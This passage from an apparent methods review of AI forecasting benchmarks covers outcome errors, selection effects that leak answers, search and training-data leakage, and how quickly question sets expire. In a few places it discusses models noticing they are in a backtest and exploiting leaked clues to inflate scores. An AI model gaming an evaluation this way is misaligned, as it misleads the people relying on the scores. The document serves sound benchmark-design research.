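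A constant forecast of 50% is always 0.5 away from the true outcome (d = 0.5), so wrongly recorded outcomes don't change its score. The more accurate a forecast is, the more these errors worsen its score, which narrows the differences between forecasters. Suppose the average gap between forecast and true outcome is 0.20 for one model and 0.25 for another. If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly (η = 5%), the errors add 0.030 to the first model's score and 0.025 to the second's. A true lead of 0.01 for the first model would shrink to 0.005, and detecting it would take about four times as many questions.

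Wrongly recorded outcomes distort scores most in sets with many near-certain questions. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 2% chance has an expected Brier score of about 0.020. If 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, the expected score rises to 0.038. Half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1, so even a low error rate could account for much of a good forecaster's score on them.

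Errors that are not random can favor one model. For example, a resolver and a forecaster built on the same model may overlook the same kinds of events. Each reversed outcome shifts the difference between two models' Brier scores on that question by twice the gap between their forecasts. If the forecasts differ by 15 percentage points, wrongly recording 2% of outcomes in one model's favor would improve its average score relative to the other's by 0.006.

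This matters for Bosse and colleagues' results because Gemini 3 Pro was both the main resolver and the best forecaster, leading GPT-5 by 0.015. With the same 15-point difference, about 5% of all outcomes would have to be wrong in its favor to explain the whole lead. That is unlikely, but a smaller bias could explain part of the lead.

### Why the logarithmic score rewards caution

The logarithmic score is more sensitive to wrongly recorded outcomes. A forecaster who gives 99.9% to an event that happens should score 0.001, but if the question is wrongly resolved No, the score is 6.9. A forecaster who expects such errors can score better by avoiding extreme probabilities, even when those probabilities are correct.

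Paleka and colleagues calculate how much caution pays in a simple case. They assume that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that a share η of outcomes is flipped at random. A forecaster who states the true probabilities has an expected score of ½ + η. A cautious forecaster does the same but never goes below t or above 1 − t, and has an expected score of

½ + η − t(1 + 2η) − ln(1 − t)

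The derivative with respect to t is −(1 + 2η) + 1/(1 − t). Setting it to zero gives the best limit:

t = 2η/(1 + 2η)

| Share of outcomes flipped | Best t | Range of forecasts | Score with true probabilities | Score with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.038 | 0.038 to 0.962 | 0.520 | 0.519 |
| 5% | 0.091 | 0.091 to 0.909 | 0.550 | 0.545 |

The gains are small because an even spread contains few events close to certainty, and they would be larger in a set with many such events. A tester who reports logarithmic scores could apply the same limits to every forecaster, based on an error rate measured beforehand, so that no model gains an advantage just by being cautious.

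The Brier score has a milder version of this problem. If the true chance is q, the chance that the question will be recorded as Yes is η + (1 − 2η)q, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving that number as the forecast. If q is 99% and η is 5%, the best forecast is 94.1%. But a forecaster who ignores the errors and says 99% scores only about 0.0024 worse on average, so there is little reward for hedging.

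### Checking a sample by hand

The tester can estimate the error rate by having a person resolve a random sample of the questions again. The table shows how precise that estimate would be at different sample sizes if 4% of the resolutions were wrong. It uses Bosse and colleagues' method to calculate the intervals and allows 13 minutes per question, though a few questions in their sample took up to 55 minutes.

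| Questions checked | Errors found | 95% interval for the error rate | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 1.2% to 13.5% | 11 |
| 100 | 4 | 1.6% to 9.8% | 22 |
| 200 | 8 | 2.1% to 7.7% | 43 |
| 400 | 16 | 2.5% to 6.4% | 87 |

For a set of a thousand or more questions, checking a sample of 200 is a sensible minimum. A sample of 100 is too small to distinguish an error rate of 2%, which would be acceptable for most comparisons, from one of 9%. Checking 400 doubles the work and makes the estimate only modestly more precise.

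The tester can use the same hours better by handling the questions on which the agents disagreed separately from the unanimous ones. In Bosse and colleagues' set, a person could check and correct all 131 disputed questions in about 28 hours. Checking a random 200 of the 1,368 unanimous questions would take another 43. If four of those 200 were wrong, the interval for the error rate among the unanimous questions would be 0.8% to 5.0%. Unanimous questions make up 91% of the set, so the remaining error rate for the whole set would be between about 0.7% and 4.6%, assuming the person made no mistakes.

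The person checking shouldn't see the recorded outcome until they have made their own decision and saved the evidence. A second person should then review every mismatch, because the first checker may be wrong.

Checking only the questions with the worst forecasts will find many wrong outcomes, but it inflates the scores because it corrects the errors that hurt the forecasters and leaves those that helped them. If the tester chooses the questions using only one model's forecasts, that model also gains an unfair advantage over the others.

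For market questions, the person checking outcomes compares the platform's outcome with the criteria as written. If the criteria support either answer, as in the Iran dispute, the tester should drop the question for every forecaster. If the platform seems to have decided wrongly, dropping the question is also safer than reversing the outcome, because traders may have been betting on the ruling they expected.

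The published result should separate wrong outcomes from missed annulments and give the sample size. For example, a tester could write, "In a random sample of 200 questions, we found five wrong outcomes and three missed annulments, a combined error rate of 4% (95% interval 2.1% to 7.7%)." If the tester then corrects those eight questions, the interval still applies to the unchecked questions.

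## Selection effects that give away answers

Even if a tester records every outcome correctly, the outcomes may have influenced which questions ended up in the test. Logical leakage occurs when a forecaster can then work out an answer just from the fact that someone is asking the question. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a time traveler from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040 and can already grade the answer. The answer must be Yes, because nobody in 2035 could rule out a discovery in the years left before 2040.

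Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let a be the chance that a question enters the test if its answer is Yes, and b the chance if its answer is No. Then

odds of Yes for a question in the test = odds of Yes on the forecast date × a/b

where the odds are the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No. If a and b are equal, the question's presence reveals nothing. If questions with the answer Yes are four times as likely to get in, an event with a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) has odds of 1 once it is in the test, which is a probability of 50%. A forecaster who correctly says 20% will then score worse than one who has learned how the tester picks questions, although that knowledge is useless for predicting the future.

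### Resolved questions with distant deadlines

Suppose 1,000 questions open on a platform at the start of 2026, each about whether some event will happen by the end of 2030. If 50 of the events happen each year, 250 questions will eventually resolve Yes and 750 No. A forecaster who can't tell which events are more likely should give each a probability of 25%.

At the end of 2026, a tester downloads every question that has resolved. All 50 resolved Yes. The other 950 are still open, because questions of this kind normally can't resolve No before their deadline.

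| Archive downloaded at the end of | Resolved Yes | Resolved No | Brier score for always saying 25% | Brier score for always saying 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 2028 | 150 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 2030 | 250 | 750 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Until the deadline passes, the sensible forecaster scores worse than a coin toss and the one who always says Yes has a perfect score.

Real archives also contain many questions with short deadlines, which makes the problem harder to notice. If we add another 1,000 questions with a deadline at the end of 2026, of which 50 come true, the archive at that date holds 1,050 resolved questions, and fewer than 5% of them have the distant deadline. A forecaster who gives 5% to the short questions and 25% to the long ones scores 0.072. Changing the 25% to 100% improves the score to 0.045. This 0.027 improvement is almost twice Gemini 3 Pro's lead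 over GPT-5 on the questions of Bosse and colleagues.

The leak can also point to No. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, a birthday she would have reached in 2026. She died in 2022, so a backtest run in 2025 could include the question with the answer No. If she had still been alive in 2025, the question would have been unresolved and left out. In general, a backtest run before a question's deadline can include the question only if its answer could be confirmed early.

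Paleka and colleagues searched two earlier sets for questions that could be answered just by knowing they had already resolved. Halawi and colleagues (2024) had collected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, without checking that both answers were possible by then. One was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved by January 2024 only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting. In PROPHET, a 2025 set by Tao and colleagues of questions resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10%.

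If a forecaster would otherwise have given these questions an average probability of 25%, exploiting the leak would improve its overall Brier score by at least 0.021 on the first set and 0.056 on PROPHET. Paleka and colleagues have no proof that any published result benefited from the leak. The ranking of models might also stay the same if they all exploited the leak equally, but there is no reason to expect that.

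### An early resolution in FABench

The FABench question "Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?" has the same flaw. Wang and colleagues accepted a Polymarket question only if it had resolved by September 16. This market could not resolve No before September 30, so the question could be in the set only if the answer was Yes.

Other questions in the set may have the same problem. The deadlines run up to 184 days after July 1, 2026, about the end of the year, but all the questions had settled by September 17. A late deadline is a strong clue when it is the last moment for an event to happen, as it is for 111 of the 287 questions. It isn't a clue when, for example, a company has until December to publish its earnings, because an early publication can settle the question either way. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of those 111 deadlines fall after mid-September.

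A model can use the clue only if it realizes that it is in a backtest. FABench prompts the model to forecast as of July 1, but the GPT-6 models ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which also gives them the actual date. A model that sees both dates has good reason to suspect that someone already knows the answers.

The models show little sign of having made much use of this. Without search, the best one scored 55.0 on the Brier Index, only 3.5 points more than a constant forecast equal to the set's Yes rate. That is reassuring about current scores, but developers who train a model on many such questions could unintentionally teach it to exploit this.

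### Choosing questions by deadline

Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. In practice, the tester filters by the scheduled deadline, plus some time for the named source to publish, and ignores whether the question has already resolved. In a test run at the end of 2026, this rule would remove all 1,000 questions in the example with 2030 deadlines, including the 50 with known outcomes.

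The rule leaves a smaller set with shorter horizons, but it is still worth applying, because the long-horizon questions it removes don't measure long-range forecasting. The rule is also necessary for old rounds of live tests. ForecastBench's questions are asked before anyone knows the outcomes, so they don't leak answers at the time. But if a tester later downloads only those that have resolved, that selection gives away answers.

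A tester who needs to keep all the questions could shorten their deadlines instead. With a deadline at the end of 2026, 50 of the 1,000 questions would resolve Yes and 950 would resolve No. The tester would have to rewrite the open questions as well as the resolved ones, and work out the new outcomes without the platform's help. The market price would no longer be usable, because it was a forecast for 2030.

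### Questions written from news reports

Questions generated from articles have a similar bias, because journalists mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues point out that the news may cover schools closing in Nevada this week but is much less likely to mention that schools in Washington stayed open. A model that turns such reports into yes-or-no questions will write mostly about events that happened.

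Specific details in a question make its existence stronger evidence of the answer. In Daily Oracle, Dai and colleagues' news-based question set, Paleka and colleagues found a question about a body in an Omira Street trash can. If the chance of such a discovery was one in a million beforehand, and the question is 100 million times as likely to exist when a body has been found as when one hasn't, the odds are 100 to 1 in favor of Yes.

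Another Daily Oracle question asks whether a recall of apple juice over arsenic will expand to several brands "totaling 133,500 cases" by September 2024. Nobody would have picked that number in advance. Each added detail lowers the probability that a careful forecaster would give, but makes it more obvious that the question writer was looking at a report. The careful forecaster answers nearly 0% and, because the answer is yes, gets close to the worst possible Brier score.

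Paleka and colleagues estimate that nobody would have asked over 90% of Daily Oracle's questions before the event, though they acknowledge that this is subjective. Both Daily Oracle and an earlier set by some of the same researchers include slightly altered versions of questions with the opposite answer. This makes the answers more balanced, but the questions are still far too specific, and a forecaster who sees two nearly identical questions can guess that the answer to one of them is Yes.

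#### Companies that disappear

Article-based sets also lack questions about things that stopped making news. If a company shut down in early 2025, the correct answer to a reasonable 2024 question about its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 would be $0. But journalists write little about a company that no longer exists, so a model working from late-2025 articles is unlikely to generate that question.

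Investors call this survivorship bias. The average return of the funds that still exist overstates how well funds did, because the failed ones have dropped out. In a backtest, this bias rewards forecasters who assume that every company will carry on as before. FABench largely avoids it for its earnings questions, because its lists of companies predate the forecast date. A company that failed afterwards would still be on the list, although the tester would need a rule for resolving a question about earnings it never reported.

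#### Hints in the wording

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenForesight's editing step had to remove answers from over 40% of the selected questions, despite an instruction in the prompt to avoid such leaks. Rewriting could save most of these questions, since the leak-removal step discarded only about 4% of the selected questions.

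Searching for the answer's text can catch a leaked name, but not an assumption that gives away part of the answer. Chandak and colleagues give an example of a valuable question that asks which company the US government will buy a stake of more than 5% in by September 2025. The forecaster has to name the company but doesn't have to predict whether the government will buy such a stake at all, which may have been the harder part.

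Resolution dates can also reveal information. In OpenForesight, the resolution date is never later than the article's publication date, so it is often the day the news came out. The question about who will become Ukraine's prime minister "by 17 July 2025" comes from a *Guardian* report of the same date. Parliament had already scheduled that vote, so the date revealed little. If the event had been unscheduled, a forecaster could have inferred from the date that something was about to happen.

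A tester can reduce both hints by rounding deadlines to the end of a month or quarter and by accepting "nobody" or "no such event" as an answer. That answer must be correct for some questions, or forecasters will learn to ignore it.

### Guessing the answers from the questions alone

Paleka and colleagues tested how much a question's wording reveals about its answer. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, to predict answers from the text of the questions, without any news articles. The model's original training data predated the events it was tested on, and they split the questions by date so that the training questions wouldn't reveal later outcomes. They also balanced the yes-or-no questions so that giving the same answer every time would be right half the time.

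| Question set | Accuracy | Chance level | Share of the distance from chance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, four options | up to 80% | 25% | 73% |
| Rebuilt version of Daily Oracle, four options | 55% | 25% | 40% |
| Metaculus | 55% | 50% | 10% |
| Manifold | 59% | 50% | 18% |

The preprint gives two different results for Daily Oracle. Its main text reports over 80% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, while its appendix reports up to 80% on questions with four options. The table follows the appendix, which describes the experiment in more detail. Either way, a model with no information about the events did far better than chance.

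For the rebuilt version, Paleka and colleagues followed the same procedure with a newer model, DeepSeek V3, and better prompts. This removed much of the problem, but the answers were still much easier to guess than answers to questions on the platforms, because even a stronger model starts from an article that reports what happened.

The platform results are harder to interpret because some patterns in the text reflect real knowledge about the world. For example, a model might learn that bills rarely pass within a month, which would also help it with future questions. An accuracy of 59% on Manifold therefore doesn't prove that leaks caused it. To separate real patterns from clues that come from hindsight, a tester could train the small model on the backtest and try it on questions written in advance, where only the real patterns should still help.

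The test is easy, and anyone releasing a generated set should run it. Distinguishing 55% accuracy from the 50% expected by chance, with the same 80% power as before, takes about 780 test questions plus the questions used for training. A set the size of FABench (287 questions) is too small, but the tester could use a few thousand extra questions generated with the same pipeline.

The tester should drop or rewrite all the questions on which the small model is confident, not just those it gets right. Suppose the model answers Yes to 100 very specific questions and is right about 80 of them. If the tester deletes only those 80, the answers to the remaining 20 are all No, and a very specific question now reliably signals No.

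### Filters that depend on who won

People wrote the questions in Hindcast before the outcomes were known, but a later filter introduced hindsight. The benchmark replays Polymarket questions and lets models search an archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments, but only those posted before the forecast date. Ye and colleagues wanted markets that Reddit users had discussed, since searching the archive would not help with others. They had a language model, Qwen3-32B, run five searches for each side of a market and grade the results.

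| What the posts contained | Points |
|---|---|
| Explicit, specific evidence for the side | +2 |
| Vague or indirect evidence for it | +1 |
| Nothing that bears on the answer | 0 |
| Evidence against the side | −1 |

The model then compared the totals and rated how well the posts supported the side that had won. Ye and colleagues kept only the markets where it rated the support strong, so a market was likely to drop out if Reddit users had confidently expected the wrong outcome.

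If Reddit posts favor the eventual winner in 70 of 100 markets and the loser in the other 30, and the tester keeps only the 70, a forecaster that always sides with Reddit scores 100%, although its accuracy across all 100 markets is 70%. Wang and colleagues also object that the set favors questions already answered in its archive. They add that sport and trading make up about half of the set because Reddit users discuss those subjects most.

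Hindcast's filter was less extreme than this example. The best model with access to the archive was right on 72.8% of the questions, so the posts were far from giving every answer away. On entertainment questions, searching made the models worse overall, because they wrongly took fans' enthusiasm for a song as evidence that it would top the chart.

But the filter does weaken Hindcast's main finding that searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. Ye and colleagues had selected markets on which the archive pointed to the right answer, so some improvement was to be expected. Qwen3-32B, which had graded the evidence for the filter, also had the largest relative improvement, 23%. The forecasting agents used the same grading scheme. The set may therefore favor markets in which Qwen3-32B finds the evidence convincing.

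Ye and colleagues then balanced the answers so that a forecaster couldn't do well by always saying No. Of the resolved markets, 106 of the 576 with the answer Yes (18%) and 110 of the 2,851 with the answer No (4%) remained, so a market was 4.8 times as likely to be kept if its answer was Yes. If nothing else about an event affected its selection, then by the formula at the start of this section, an event with a 20% chance on the forecast date has a 54% chance of being a Yes once it is in the set.

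Both steps have alternatives that don't use the outcome. The tester could keep markets with plenty of relevant posts, whichever side the posts support. For balance, the tester could choose markets whose prices on the forecast date were spread evenly around 50%.

#### Three filters in Forecast-Dojo

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays 1,568 Polymarket events and has models forecast each one at several past dates. A language model checks that the news archive covers each event without being given the outcome. This is a clear improvement on Hindcast, but three of the rules based on market data do use the outcome.

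One filter requires enough trading on most days for prices to be meaningful, but it counts only trades in the option that won. If ten candidates run for an office and an outsider whom few people bet on wins, the event can fail the filter even if trading in the favorites was heavy. In the evaluation period, the filter cut the number of events from 7,590 to 423. Most of the removed events probably had little trading in any option, so it is unclear how many were surprise wins. Counting only the winner's trades makes no difference for yes-or-no events, which have a single market, but 190 of the 230 events in the final evaluation set have several options.

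Another rule removes events that were too predictable, meaning that the market gave the actual winner an average probability of more than about 95%. Suppose the market steadily gave one side 97% in each of 100 events, and that this probability was accurate. On average, that side would win 97 times, and the rule would remove all 97 events. It would keep the three upsets, because the market gave the winner only 3%. A forecaster who also said 97% would then be scored only on the events where the favorite lost.

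The third rule keeps an event whose price moved little in total only if the price moved, on balance, towards the outcome that came true. This helps forecasters who assume a recent trend will continue.

The last two rules together removed only about a tenth of the events that reached them, so their effect on the average score is probably modest. The effect is also hard to predict, because the trading rule removes surprise winners while the predictability rule favors them. The researchers could avoid all three problems by counting trades in every option, using the market's highest probability regardless of which option won, and measuring the size of price movements regardless of direction.

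### What writing questions in advance avoids

If questions are written and filtered before their outcomes are known, nobody can select them by outcome, so a equals b in the formula. A question about a company's future revenue stays in the set even if the company later fails, and a question about an obscure event is equally likely to be included whether or not the event happens.

This works only if the tester waits until the last deadline and then scores every question. Bosse and colleagues set all their deadlines by December 31, 2025, and began resolving the questions on January 15, 2026, so both answers were possible for each one. If they had scored only the questions that had resolved by November, events that happened early would have been overrepresented, as they are in a market archive.

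Annulments can still remove questions because of later events. The US government shutdown, for example, left one of Bosse and colleagues' questions without data. If shutdowns also affect the statistics being forecast, the remaining questions will include too few unusual values. About 4% of questions needed annulment, so this can't distort the results much.

Generating questions in advance also doesn't prevent the writers from favoring questions that tend to have the same answer. For example, questions about institutions' announced plans almost always resolved No. These included whether Canada Post and its union would ratify their collective agreements by a given date, and whether the European Union would meet various policy deadlines.

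A forecaster in October 2025 could have known that large institutions are slow, and the same knowledge will be useful next year, so this is not logical leakage. The problem is that one simple lesson can improve the score on many questions at once. The forecasts of the models that Bosse and colleagues tested did not fully reflect this lesson. The models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, while only 29% of the questions resolved Yes.

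Lowering every forecast by a model's average excess improves the Brier score by the square of that excess, an improvement of between 0.006 and 0.016 here. The upper end is about as large as the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. A developer who adjusted a model on one such question set could therefore improve its score on the next as much as by switching to a better model, even though the adjusted model would be no better at telling which plans will succeed. A limit on the number of questions about announced plans, similar to a limit on questions per template, would reduce this effect.

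## Leaks through training data and search, and how soon a set expires

A question doesn't test forecasting ability if the forecaster has already read the answer, even if the question was chosen without hindsight. Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster through the model's training data or an agent's searches. The risk of leakage depends partly on where the question came from.

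### What is public about each kind of question

A market question's web page shows its wording, its price and eventually its outcome, and the question text sometimes links to that page. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), which tests an agent on old ForecastBench questions, gives the example of a link to a Manifold market about the chess champion Ding Liren. An agent that opens such a link during a backtest may find the outcome, so Murphy blocks these addresses in both the search tool and the page reader.

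Market prices from after the forecast date also leak information, because they reflect later news. Market pages can enter training data long before a question resolves. Paleka and colleagues mention a Manifold question on whether an AI would win at least bronze at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. Comments from before the forecast date are legitimate information, but a model that has read them may be copying the crowd.

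A generated question has no public page unless the tester publishes the set. FutureSearch released BTF-2 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. The release includes the outcome of every question and a written explanation, so any model that later trains on a copy could memorize the answers.

Keeping the questions private prevents this, but news about the events is still public. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, point out that a model can learn an outcome from such text without seeing the question. New wording may make it harder for the model to use what it remembers. Zhang and Stadie cite research in which scores on questions written or reworded by language models did not fall after the training cutoff, even though the models had been exposed to the material. Generated questions may therefore leak somewhat less than market questions about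 the same events, but they can still leak.

Template questions pose a separate problem because statistics offices revise their figures. An agent that downloads an economic series today and cuts it off at the forecast date may still see revised values that weren't available then. Murphy acknowledges that limiting a data tool by date doesn't solve this, so the tester needs the figures as first published.

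### Why a date limit on search is not enough

Search engines let users restrict results to a date range, and many backtests have relied on this. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organization that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January through September 2024. The Nobel committee announced the prize in October, but one result dated January 14 highlighted the award.

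In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how common such failures are. They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions, set the search date limit to the day each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model then graded how much information from after that date each page contained.

| Questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
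|---|---|---|
| contained major later information | 71% | 81% |
| revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had changed since they were first published, such as a missile database from 2017 that included launches up to 2023. Other pages were old but had new material around them, such as a 2016 article beside a link to news of a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. Checking the date printed on a page doesn't catch every leak, since one page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by not mentioning an event, as when a timeline of US-Iranian conflict ran to 2025 without a war and so answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

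El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on scores by giving different groups of pages to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On 93 questions from 2025, its Brier score was 0.242 with pages free of later information, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with only the pages that revealed the answer or contained other major later information. An ordinary backtest would show a smaller effect, because all 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer and the model received the leaking pages without the rest. Still, the improvement is eleven times the gap between the two best agents that Liptay and colleagues tested on BTF-2.

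Search leaks less when the forecast date is recent. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained information from after the forecast date, compared with 27% for questions from 2025, probably because older pages have had more time to change.

A search engine's ranking can leak information about later events even when every page is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, before the COVID-19 pandemic, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. No filter on page content can catch this, because the hint is in which pages appear first.

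### Frozen collections and screened search

One defense is to save the pages before anyone knows the outcome. For each BTF-2 question, FutureSearch stored about 10,100 pages in advance, and the agent's search tool returns only stored pages. This keeps later text out, but agents can't read anything the collectors failed to save. Wang and colleagues point out that the tool ranks results with a live Google search before dropping pages outside the collection. Pages that became prominent because of later events can therefore still rank higher.

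FABench combines a stored archive with the live web. Its archive for July 1, 2026 holds old revisions of 684 Wikipedia articles and about 20.1 million English news pages captured before that date. Using the capture date avoids relying on the dates publishers print. Lu and Zhang found printed dates from 1995 to 2029 in a similar news archive, so they used capture dates instead. None of the 10,000 articles they retrieved broke the date limit.

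FABench's web search reaches company and regulator pages that a news archive often lacks. FABench blocks 14 prediction-market sites, removes menus and advertisements, and replaces current Wikipedia pages with old revisions. A language model then reviews every other page without seeing the question or its answer. It withholds the whole page if the text contains information from after July 1 or if the timing is unclear. In the runs that used only web search, the model withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages.

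| | BTF-2 | FABench archive | FABench web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| When someone saves the pages | Before the outcome, for each question | Before the forecast date, for news in general | Only when an agent finds them |
| Later text in the pages | No | No | Possible if the reviewer misses it |
| Ranking | Live Google search | Calculated from the archive alone | Live Google search |
| Same results every time | Not always | Yes | No |

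Wang and colleagues also had a model review 3,087 pages twice, once at low reasoning effort and once at high. The two reviews agreed on 95.7% of the pages, and the high-effort review found later information in only 14 pages (0.5%) that the low-effort review had passed. Since the same model did both reviews, it may have missed some leaks both times.

Audits of other filters found somewhat higher rates. *OracleProto* (2026) reports leaks in 1.37% of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter. Murphy's audit flagged 1.5% of the results that the agent saw. Because an agent reads many results per question, 14 of the 76 questions with web searches had at least one flagged result. The filter had also removed 30% of the results that the audit considered clean, so the forecaster lost some legitimate evidence.

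FABench's scores suggest that any remaining leaks had little effect. With the archive alone, agents improved about four fifths as much as they did with both the archive and web search. With web search alone, they scored 0.9 points higher on the Brier Index than with the archive alone, and some of that lead probably came from legitimate pages that the archive lacked. Leaks could still have added more than 0.9 points, because they could also have made up for useful articles that the web search missed.

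An archive with capture dates and its own ranking is the safer default for a new backtest. Screened web search is worth adding for subjects the news covers poorly, as long as the tester also reports scores from the archive alone.

### Training cutoffs need a margin

No search tool can remove what a model learned in training, so the forecast date has to come after the training cutoff. But developers state cutoffs to tell users where a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, and the training data may still include some later information. Paleka and colleagues recommend waiting a few months past the stated cutoff or using the model's release date, which is a firm limit if the developer doesn't update the model afterwards.

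Tests of the newest models rarely have room for such a margin. Claude Opus 5.5 has a stated cutoff of June 2026, at most a month before FABench's forecast date. The five open-weight models in the main comparison have no cutoff stated by their developers.

Wang and colleagues checked for memorized outcomes by testing models without search. They used 110 market questions from FABench's earlier set for March 1, 2026, all of which had resolved by the end of April. The models, all released after March 1, scored between 57.0 and 58.4 on the Brier Index, while forecasting the Yes rate for every question scored 57.0. Widespread memorization is therefore unlikely, but small leaks are still possible.

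### Why scores before and after the cutoff cannot settle it

A common way to test for leakage is to compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on questions that resolved after. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, its training data may have included the answers.

Zhang and Stadie applied this test to five leading models, using ForecastBench market questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. The outcomes could not have been in the training data, so no model should have failed. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half, and four of the five models failed because they did significantly better on the earlier half relative to the crowd forecast, by 0.044 to 0.061 on the Brier score.

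The likely reason is that a model's training data is legitimately more informative about events close to its cutoff, just as someone who last read a newspaper in June will forecast July better than December. Around a real cutoff, this advantage affects scores in the same way as memorized outcomes, and Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate the two. If a model has a Brier score of 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff, its score without memorization could be 0.15 or anything worse. More questions don't narrow that range, and equal scores on both sides of the cutoff don't prove that a test is free of leaks.

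### How much a partial leak is worth

Zhang and Stadie also give a simple formula for the gain from a leak. Suppose the model would honestly forecast h, the outcome is y, and leaked information moves the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome:

p = (1 − w)h + wy

The remaining error is (1 − w)(h − y), so the Brier score falls from (h − y)² to (1 − w)²(h − y)². The gain is

(h − y)² × [1 − (1 − w)²] = (h − y)² × w(2 − w)

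For w = 0.5, the factor is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so a leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth gives three quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer. The table shows this for an event that happened and that the model would have given a 30% chance without the leak.

| w | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 19% |
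| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

If the forecast without the leak had been 95%, perfect knowledge of the outcome would have improved the score by only 0.0025. Leaks therefore matter most on hard questions and surprising outcomes. A model with leaked information can gain more on a generated set from which the tester has removed the easy questions than on a market archive full of near-certain ones.

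To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on nearly identical documents, but only one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, which is as large as many differences between rival forecasters, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 16 documents per question, the formula's prediction was consistent with the results in four of five difficulty groups, but it overestimated the gain on the hardest questions. The experiment was additional training of one medium-sized model, so the gains may differ for leading models.

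### Measuring leakage with an outside reference

A tester can't measure leakage from the model's own scores alone. One approach is to look for a sudden change in the scores at a known training cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Another is to compare the model with one whose training ended before all the events but whose legitimate knowledge fades at a similar rate.

Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage when they compared GPT-5.5's scores with those of two older GPT models that had made live forecasts for ForecastBench. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger on questions that resolved just before its December 2025 cutoff than on those that resolved just after. In comparisons with a matched model, they found no significant leakage at the tested dates in five models that the simple check would have flagged. But those comparisons could reliably detect only effects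 of roughly 0.05 to 0.10, which are far larger than the gaps that usually separate leading models.

Both approaches also need a measure of each question's difficulty that the model's training can't have affected. Zhang and Stadie use the crowd forecast, which is available for all 1,646 of their market questions. Most generated questions have no crowd forecast. A tester could save forecasts from people or older models when writing the questions, but would have to show that these measure difficulty as well as crowd forecasts do.

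### When a question set expires

A question set can no longer fairly test a model once the model's training data extends past the forecast date. A model trained on data up to August 1, 2026 might have learned the outcomes of FABench questions that resolved in July. It couldn't have learned the September outcomes, but its training data would include a month of news from after the July 1 forecast date, so its forecasts wouldn't be comparable with those of older models.

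A question set can expire within months. In April 2026, Liptay and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.7, which has a January 2026 cutoff, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025, the forecast date of the BTF-2 questions. They limited their main comparison to models with earlier cutoffs. Researchers can still use BTF-2 to compare those models, or to test new prompts and search tools with them, but can no longer use it to rank the newest models.

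The period that a backtest of a new model can cover is also short. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, about three months after its stated cutoff. A backtest run on the release date could use only events from that summer, and the recommended margin would exclude most of them. Paleka and colleagues warn that backtesting may become impossible if developers start updating their models continuously.

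### Renewing each kind of set

Market questions are the easiest to replace, because platforms keep resolving new ones and storing their prices. Ye and colleagues released a program that can select a new Hindcast set as more Polymarket markets resolve. But their Reddit archive ends in January 2026, so later forecast dates need newer posts. The tester also has to wait for the questions' scheduled deadlines, because using only those that resolved early would cause logical leakage.

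A set with a frozen collection like BTF-2's takes more planning. The tester has to write the questions and save thousands of pages for each one while the outcomes are still unknown, because the pages can't be collected later. Suppose a developer is expected to release a model in September with training data up to the end of June. To have ten-week questions ready by then, the tester must write them and collect the pages around July 1. If the developer extends the training data to August, the set has expired for that model before its first use.

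FABench's news archive grows independently of the questions, so a tester can wait until a model comes out and then choose a forecast date after its cutoff. The tester still has to wait for the events to resolve, and questions written afterwards again risk being shaped by hindsight. Web pages also need a new review for each forecast date, but this is fairly cheap. Wang and colleagues spent about $1,200 on reviews across all their runs.

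Testers can combine the two approaches by using a general news archive with monthly batches of questions written in advance, so they don't have to save thousands of pages for each question. When a new model comes out, they would use the batches that were written after its training cutoff and whose deadlines have all passed.

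## Comparing scores from different question sets

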